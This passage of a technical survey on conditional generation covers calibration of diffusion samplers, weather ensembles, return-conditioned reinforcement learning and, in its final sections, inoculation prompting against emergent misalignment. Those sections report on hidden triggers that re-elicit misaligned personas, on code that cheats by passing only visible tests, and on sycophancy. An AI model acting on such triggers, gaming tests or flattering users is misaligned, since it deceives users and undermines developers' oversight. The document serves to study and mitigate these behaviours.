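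The imaging experiments covered inverse scattering (recovering an object from the way it scatters waves), MRI from incomplete scanner data, and a fluid-flow problem. Each model took the measurement as an extra input and was first trained in the ordinary way. All the models were strongly overconfident after this training, and more of it didn't help. Remy and colleagues then continued training with the energy score, CRPS applied to each pixel, or the new loss.

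Coverage error here is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal. Mira, a score that none of the methods trains on, is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one.

| Problem | Coverage error, better scoring rule | Coverage error, new loss | Methods in Mira's calibrated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | 0.17 | 0.11 | All three |
| Inverse scattering | 0.35 | 0.28 | New loss only |
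| MRI | Lowest (energy score) | Higher | New loss only |

On inverse scattering, the new loss scored 0.68 on Mira, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 for the scoring rules. But the new loss's coverage error was 0.28 out of a possible 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with its Mira score. I would not call a model calibrated based on one score when another is this far off. The two scores also conflict on MRI.

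The new loss widened the samples' spread by 15% to 58% compared with ordinary training. The average of the samples stayed about as accurate, except on MRI, where it got slightly worse. Individual samples scored worse on all three problems, as expected when calibration improves. In the example with the noisy reading, a perfect sampler's draws have an average squared error of 1, half from the truth's variance and half from the sampler's. A model that always returns the mean has an error of 0.5, so judging samples one by one favors models with too little spread.

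The improvement on MRI did not hold with more sampling steps. Remy and colleagues trained the models with 20 steps. With 100 or 500 steps, the models for the other two problems stayed in Mira's calibrated range, but the MRI model left it and did worse than the model with only ordinary training. The MRI model had probably learned, in part, to compensate for the errors of a 20-step sampler.

The problem also seems much smaller in low dimensions. On four standard simulators with few unknowns, ordinary training was already nearly calibrated, and only two of 48 comparisons between methods had a clear winner.

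### Comparing samplers with exact samples

Samplers such as DPS use no paired training data and only approximate how well a half-denoised sample fits the measurement. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) tests three of them on signals simple enough that a slow method, Gibbs sampling, can produce samples from the true conditional distribution. Each signal is a list of 64 numbers, with every number equal to the previous one plus a random jump. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws some of the unknowns given the rest.

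The same method can use a nearly perfect denoiser instead of the neural network, which leaves the approximation as the main source of error. The table shows how often 90% regions contained the true signal when the method used that denoiser to sharpen a blurred signal.

| Sampler | Gaussian jumps | Jumps that are sometimes exactly zero | Jumps with very extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Gibbs) | 89% | 90% | 91% |
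| DPS | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| DiffPIR | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| DPnP | 12% | 31% | 6% |

The test ranks the samples from most to least probable and counts the truth as covered if it is at least as probable as the sample nine tenths of the way down, so a calibrated sampler should score about 90%. Across all 24 combinations of task and jump type, the exact sampler's coverage was between 86% and 92%. None of the diffusion samplers was calibrated. Coverage of 100% is no better than 0%, because a sampler that produces only very improbable signals scores 100%.

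DiffPIR reached 92% by luck, since the average of its samples in that setting had a squared error roughly 250 times that of the best possible estimate.

Coverage can fall to near zero even when a sampler's spread is only moderately too small, because each region covers all 64 numbers at once. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed, and the spread was 20% too small for each, the sampler's 90% regions would contain the truth only about 11% of the time. With a spread 30% too small, they would contain it less than 1% of the time. Zach and colleagues also tuned the samplers to make the average of their samples accurate, and tuning for coverage might have helped. But developers commonly tune for accuracy too, so users who want error bars still can't rely on these samplers.

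*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar comparison on four physics problems. In one, the sampler must infer how easily fluid flows through underground rock from measurements at a few wells that monitor stored carbon dioxide. To build a reference for such a problem, the researchers drew many candidates, simulated the measurements for each, and gave more weight to candidates whose simulated measurements better fitted the real ones.

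In theory, the strength of the pull towards the measurement should depend only on how noisy the instrument is. In practice, a strong pull made the samples fit the measurement but often made them too similar, as strong guidance does in image models. A weak pull kept the variety but biased the average, and no single setting fixed both problems. Some samplers had an average close to the reference but the wrong spread, so checking only the average would have missed the error. Samplers that treat the unknown as a continuous function instead of a fixed grid of pixels did well on several of the tasks.

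The references are themselves approximate. Yao and colleagues keep 100 samples for each, and even 100 equally weighted samples would estimate a standard deviation only to within about 7%. That is precise enough to detect large errors in spread, but not to rank samplers whose spread is nearly right.

Some comparisons don't test calibration. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) used four methods to design gas turbine combustors with a given performance. Flow matching did clearly better than the others. With a target of 0.02 for how unevenly fuel and air mix, its designs averaged 0.0204, while those from a traditional Bayesian method averaged 0.086. The paper also looks at how varied the designs are, which is useful to an engineer who wants alternatives. But the four methods produced different distributions of designs for the same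 target, so at most one can be right. The Bayesian method might have served as the reference, but it missed the target by the widest margin.

### Why the steered samplers fail

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, found a way to look inside the sampling process. If the training examples $x_1, x_2, \dots$ stand in for the whole distribution, the fit that DPS approximates becomes a sum that a computer can calculate:

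$$p(y \mid x_t) = \sum_i w_i(x_t)\, p(y \mid x_i), \qquad w_i(x_t) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - a_t x_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Each weight is the probability that the noisy sample came from that example. For any kind of measurement, the result approaches the truth as the number of examples grows, so a researcher can compare an approximation with it at every step.

The approximations can be far off even when the clean value can take only two values. Suppose it is −1 or 1, equally often, and an instrument with an error of standard deviation 0.5 reads 0.8. Halfway through sampling, with $a_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 = 0.5$ and a noisy value of 0, the exact formula gives an upward push of 1.41. DPS gives 4.53 because it treats its estimate of the clean value, here 0, as certain. Methods that assume a Gaussian spread around the estimate give only 0.91. A more precise instrument keeps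 increasing the DPS push, but the exact push at this point can't exceed 1.41, because even a perfect reading only determines which of the two values is right.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that the popular approximations misjudge the spread at intermediate steps, and the errors persist into the finished samples. The samplers produced the different kinds of answer in the wrong proportions. They also produced spurious answers, either plausible signals that contradicted the measurement or signals that fit the measurement but looked like nothing in the training data. The Gaussian methods tended to settle on one kind of signal too early.

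This can happen even when the measurement is linear and the possible answers form a single cluster, provided the signals form several clusters before anyone measures them. Photographs and medical scans surely form such clusters.

### Realistic samples that are wrong

A calibrated sampler can still be wrong most of the time if the context gives little information. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Feed-Forward to Flow* with points in eight tight clusters around a circle. The context is a noisy hint about which cluster a point belongs to, and they vary the amount of noise. They train a flow model on pairs of points and hints and compare it with an exact sampler.

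With the weakest hints, the model's 15-step samples fell within the clusters, but only 14.2% fell in the correct one. The exact sampler reached 14.6%, and random guessing would give 12.5%. As the hints improved, both rates rose together, to about 52% for the model and 51% for the exact sampler, then to 90% for both, and finally to 100%. The model therefore sampled clusters in the right proportions at every level of context. With the weakest hints, any one sample looked realistic but was probably in the wrong cluster, and inspecting it alone would not reveal the error. Drawing several samples for the same hint would reveal the uncertainty, because they would land in different clusters.

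Running the same model for a single step gave the average of the possible answers. With weak hints, that average lay inside the circle, far from every cluster, but it had a lower squared error than the realistic samples.

With perfect hints, the model's samples had about 37% less variance within the cluster than they should have. Wang and colleagues reran the sampler with an ideal denoiser and got nearly the same shortfall, so the cause was the small number of sampling steps, not the training. The gap narrowed with 50 steps.

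Context had the same effect when the flow model generated new views of a scene from photographs. When the photographs left much of the new view undetermined, the flow model's pictures looked far more realistic than those of a model that predicts the view directly, but they matched the real view less closely pixel by pixel. With more informative photographs, the flow model also matched the real view better.

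### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasting is the best-known success for calibrated conditional generation. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, and compare its spread with its error. If the truth behaves like one more member of an ensemble of $M$ forecasts, then

$$\text{typical error of the ensemble average} = \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{M}} \times \text{spread}$$

where both are root-mean-square values over many forecasts. With 50 members and a spread of 1.00 °C, the average should be off by about 1.01 °C. A larger error means that the ensemble is overconfident.

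GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, generates the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from the current state and the state 12 hours earlier, then repeats this on its own output to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning*, found that the spread of its forecasts generally matched their error about as well as in ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble. They also trained a similar network to give a single best forecast and ran it from slightly different starting states. The resulting ensemble was overconfident, so varying the input did not make up for the model having learned only the average.

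The match between spread and error is only an average, so an ensemble of past weather for the same date would pass this test while ignoring today's weather. GenCast also had a better CRPS than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. CRPS is better for forecasts that are both calibrated and narrow. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone that GenCast's samples show the right amount of uncertainty.

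A successor, FGN, learns by minimising CRPS at each location separately. That objective does not measure whether neighbouring places vary together realistically. This matters for flood forecasts, which depend on rain across a whole river basin. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report in *Skillful Joint Probabilistic Weather Forecasting from Marginals* that the model learned realistic joint patterns anyway.

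Weather forecasting has two advantages over reconstructing images from scanner data. The model trains directly on decades of paired earlier and later weather states, so it doesn't need to approximate how well a half-denoised sample fits a measurement. Developers can also check forecasts against the actual weather within days, which gives them a constant supply of new tests.

### Language models as samplers

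Nearly all the models that Zhao, Du and Wang tested failed to sample correctly from a distribution stated in the prompt when each draw was a separate request. A stated distribution should be the easiest case, because the right answer is in the context and a tester can compare the outputs with it exactly. The median pass rate rose to 13% when a model wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply. A model can then use its earlier draws to even out the proportions, although draws that do this are no longer independent.

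Having a model answer as members of a group is harder, because the model must also reproduce how the group's opinions vary. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt the personas of survey respondents and rate social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large American survey, but the answers varied less than real people's. The imaging models had the same fault, and a researcher who checked only the averages would miss it. The version of ChatGPT used in the study is now old.

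Samples can match the whole population and still be wrong for each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. If a model generates 60% supporters in both groups, it matches the overall figure exactly, even though its output doesn't depend on the group. The error shows up only when the samples are compared with real data within each group.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate it. This suggests asking the model for the percentages and using a random number generator to draw the answers. The draws then follow the stated percentages, but those percentages can still be wrong if the model has learned too little about the group.

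## Does asking for a good outcome produce one?

Asking for a good outcome sometimes produces one. A developer can label each training example with a score for how well it turned out, then ask for a high score when sampling. This works if the score depends only on what the model does and the training data contain enough high scores. If luck affects the score, the model learns to copy lucky gambles, and more data doesn't fix this.

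A label can also help keep bad behaviour out of a model. In inoculation prompting, developers train on examples of behaviour they don't want, paired with a prompt that asks for it, and leave the prompt out when they use the model. The behaviour becomes much rarer, but prompts that resemble the training prompt often bring it back.

### Asking for a score

Reinforcement learning teaches a program to choose actions that earn reward. Conventional methods estimate how much each action will earn in the long run. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead treated the problem as conditional generation in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer on recorded runs of video games and simulated robots, written as sequences of states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go at each step is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, so a run with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 has returns-to-go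 of 2, 2 and 1.

The network learns to predict the next action from what came before, including the current return-to-go. To get a good run, the user sets the first return-to-go to a high score, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. CQL, a strong conventional method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the recorded actions averaged 46.4. The Decision Transformer roughly matched CQL or beat it on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and CQL scored 104.

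Much of the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain imitation may come from ignoring bad runs. Imitating only the best 10% of the data did about as well on several tasks. However, a developer can find the best percentage only by trying several in the real environment, whereas the Decision Transformer trains on all the data. *RvS* (2021) describes a general version in which the user can ask the model to reach a particular goal instead of a score.

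Text models can take similar labels. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from texts that began with a control code, such as one for product reviews followed by a star rating. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used a scoring model to tag pieces of training text as good or bad, so that users could later ask for "good" text. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that adding descriptions during early training can improve a model's behaviour. These methods need labelled data, which can be expensive.

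### Why the model copies luck

Bayes' rule gives the policy that a perfectly trained model would learn. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recordings contain action $a$ in situation $s$, and the user asks for a total score of $g$, the model chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The model therefore imitates the recordings, but gives more weight to actions that often came before the requested score.

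Suppose a safe action always pays 50, and a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Half the recorded choices are safe and half are gambles. The safe action never pays 100, so a model asked for 100 always gambles and earns 10 on average.

| Score requested | How often the model gambles | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 50 or more | 9% | 46.4 |

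The model gambles whether the user asks for the best score or the worst. It is perfectly calibrated, since everyone who earned 100 in the recordings had gambled. But it learned which action the winners had taken, while the user wanted the action that earns the most on average.

Asking for "50 or more" works quite well here, but the result depends on whose choices were recorded. If 95% of those choices were gambles, the model would gamble about 66% of the time and earn about 24 on average.

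Quality tags on text avoid this problem when a fixed rule computes the score from the text alone. But scoring mistakes have much the same effect as luck, because a perfect model asked for good text would also imitate bad texts wrongly tagged as good. A tag based on share counts would be worse, because shares also depend on timing and on who posted the text.

### When asking for a high score works

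Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far a perfectly trained model can fall short of the requested score. It requires three conditions:

1. The recordings reach the requested score from each starting point with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic, meaning that an action has something other than its usual result with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
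3. The program lowers the target by each reward it receives, as the Decision Transformer does.

If each step pays between 0 and 1 and a run has $H$ steps, the average shortfall is at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For example, suppose a run has ten steps and a maximum score of 10 points, and 5% of the recorded runs reach the target. If one action in 10,000 has an unusual result, the model falls short of the target by at most 0.22 points. If one action in 100 does, the limit is 22 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

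Changing the target doesn't always help. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the good action earns 1 point 90% of the time and the bad action earns it 10% of the time, but the recordings contain the good action only 10% of the time. Among the recorded runs that earned the point, half took the good action and half took the bad one. A model asked for a score of 1 copies that split and earns 0.5 on average, while always taking the good action would earn 0.9. The only other score in the recordings is 0, and asking for that gives a worse result.

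Even in a game with no randomness, a good score may be too rare in the training data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe such a game, in which the first move leads to one of two places. In the better place each good move earns 1 point, but the recorded player made good moves only one time in ten. In the worse place each good move earns half a point, and the player made good moves half the time. A total of 3 points takes three good moves in the better place (a chance of 1 in 1,000) and six in the worse one (1 in 64), so a model asked for 3 usually goes to the worse place. It would go to the better place only if asked for a score too high for the worse one, and with 20 steps fewer than one recorded run in ten billion has such a score.

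Conventional methods avoid this because they learn from single steps instead of whole runs. They can also do trajectory stitching. Suppose some recorded runs go from a house to a crossroads and then take a wrong turn, while others start elsewhere, pass the same crossroads and reach a shop. A conventional method can combine them into a route from the house to the shop. Return conditioning generally can't, even with unlimited data, because no recorded run from the house reached the shop.

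In experiments that matched the theory, they trained policies to steer a simulated point towards a goal, using recordings of a point that drifted at random. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, return conditioning worked well. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded run had a positive total reward, and return-conditioned models never learned to get one.

Conventional methods did better than the Decision Transformer on most of the standard benchmark datasets tested, especially in mazes that required stitching. The Decision Transformer did best on a set of only 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, but conventional methods caught up with 5,000 expert demonstrations. Return conditioning therefore seems most useful when the environment is predictable and the data are few but good.

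### Taking luck out of the label

Most of those benchmarks have little or no randomness, which hid the problem with luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built three tasks that involve chance: a gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes leaves the right-hand column unguarded, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048.

They also proved that a model trained this way can reliably produce an outcome that appears in its data only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A score of 100 in the example doesn't meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

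Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's score with an average over similar runs:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups. Training rewards groupings that help to predict the player's actions, and penalises those that help to predict the environment's response.
2. A second network estimates the average score of each group.
3. The policy trains as before, with these averages as its labels.

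In the example, the gambles would form one group labeled 10 and the safe choices another labeled 50, so the safe action would now have the higher label.

The table gives the best average score each method reached in Paster and colleagues' tests, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
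| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the return-conditioned model at most 0.2 on Connect Four, not 0.8, so the size of ESPER's lead there is uncertain. On 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested scores.

ESPER has to predict how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is hard, and its results can vary with the training settings. It also doesn't address stitching, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the central limitation of Decision Transformers. The textbook covers two variants aimed at this problem. QDT relabels the recordings with values from a conventional method, and Elastic DT changes how much of the past the model uses, so that it can ignore an earlier bad run.

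*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reweighting formula to several totals at once, one for each objective, so a user could ask for a high reward together with few safety violations. But few recorded runs may have achieved both, and results can fall further short of the request as that combination becomes rarer.

### Inoculation prompting

Outcome labels can also separate unwanted behaviour from the rest of what a model learns. Tan and colleagues developed this method independently of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who describe it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

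In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. GPT-4.1 answered in English, often in capitals, although no training answer had been in English.

In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of training with the Spanish instruction depended on the test prompt. The model answered in English capitals 75% of the time when told to be concise, but 35% without that request. After training with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time under either prompt.

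Training with the instruction probably changes the model's general habits less because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The logarithmic training penalty falls from 6.9 to 0.01, so the model has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish.

The main practical use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, emergent misalignment nearly disappeared, though the models still wrote insecure code. A similar prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

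*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Inoculation Adapters* that Anthropic researchers reported a 75% to 90% reduction during the company's own reinforcement learning.

Wichers and colleagues tested four other cases: code that cheats by passing only the visible test, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who propose answers to mathematics problems, and abusive replies on Reddit. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, so developers can screen prompts without training a model with each one. The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave"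 to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

The result on flattery may not hold up. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the mathematics test to remove shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's wrong answer. Suppressing agreement isn't enough here, because the model also has to give the right answer.

### How the behaviour comes back

If every training example includes the inoculation prompt, the data contain no evidence about what the model should do without it. Robot recordings have a similar gap when each scene is always paired with the same instruction. Low rates of bad behaviour in ordinary tests may therefore mean only that the model has learned to misbehave in some contexts and not others.

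Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched for those contexts in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in the format of those questions. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, but inoculation clearly failed in one.

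When the inoculation prompt returned, the rate rose to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. Some prompts that only resembled it also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt did much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording, so these figures are better read as a warning than as typical rates.

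Shared words seem to matter as much as meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for "quarantine" in its training prompts. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 under the default prompt to 0.51 under a quarantine prompt, and prompts stating that the model was not in quarantine often raised it too. But *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

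Ordinary training data can also create hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a dataset of 20% insecure code and 80% normal conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template. A developer who doesn't know what is in the bad data is unlikely to guess such a trigger.

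Training with a fixed prompt can also suppress behaviour developers want to keep. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even an arbitrary training prompt can tie everything the model learns to that prompt. Varying the prompt's wording across examples restored the wanted behaviour but also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour.

### Reducing the leaks

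Training that is closer to what companies do seems to reduce misalignment without eliminating it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they used that prompt again at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on answers it generated itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training examples lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate with the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

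A more direct remedy is to show the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) included clean examples that showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, and kept the inoculation prompt on the other examples. The clean examples were 5% of the training data, repeated until they made up 25% of training.

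Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced leaks every time and on average preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the gain. Bad examples that slipped into the clean set increased leaks substantially, while good examples left among the inoculated ones did little harm, so developers should keep any example they are unsure about out of the clean set. The models still produced the bad behaviour when explicitly asked for it.

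Riché, Tan and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small add-on to the network, which they first trained to show only the unwanted behaviour. They attached it while a second adapter learned the real task, then deleted the first. This also works for behaviour that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model didn't know. Models trained this way learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting failed to keep the cipher out.

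The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also preserved less of the wanted behaviour. Versions that preserved more of it left more triggers. Adapters did better on average over nine test cases, but the uncertainty is too large to establish by how much.
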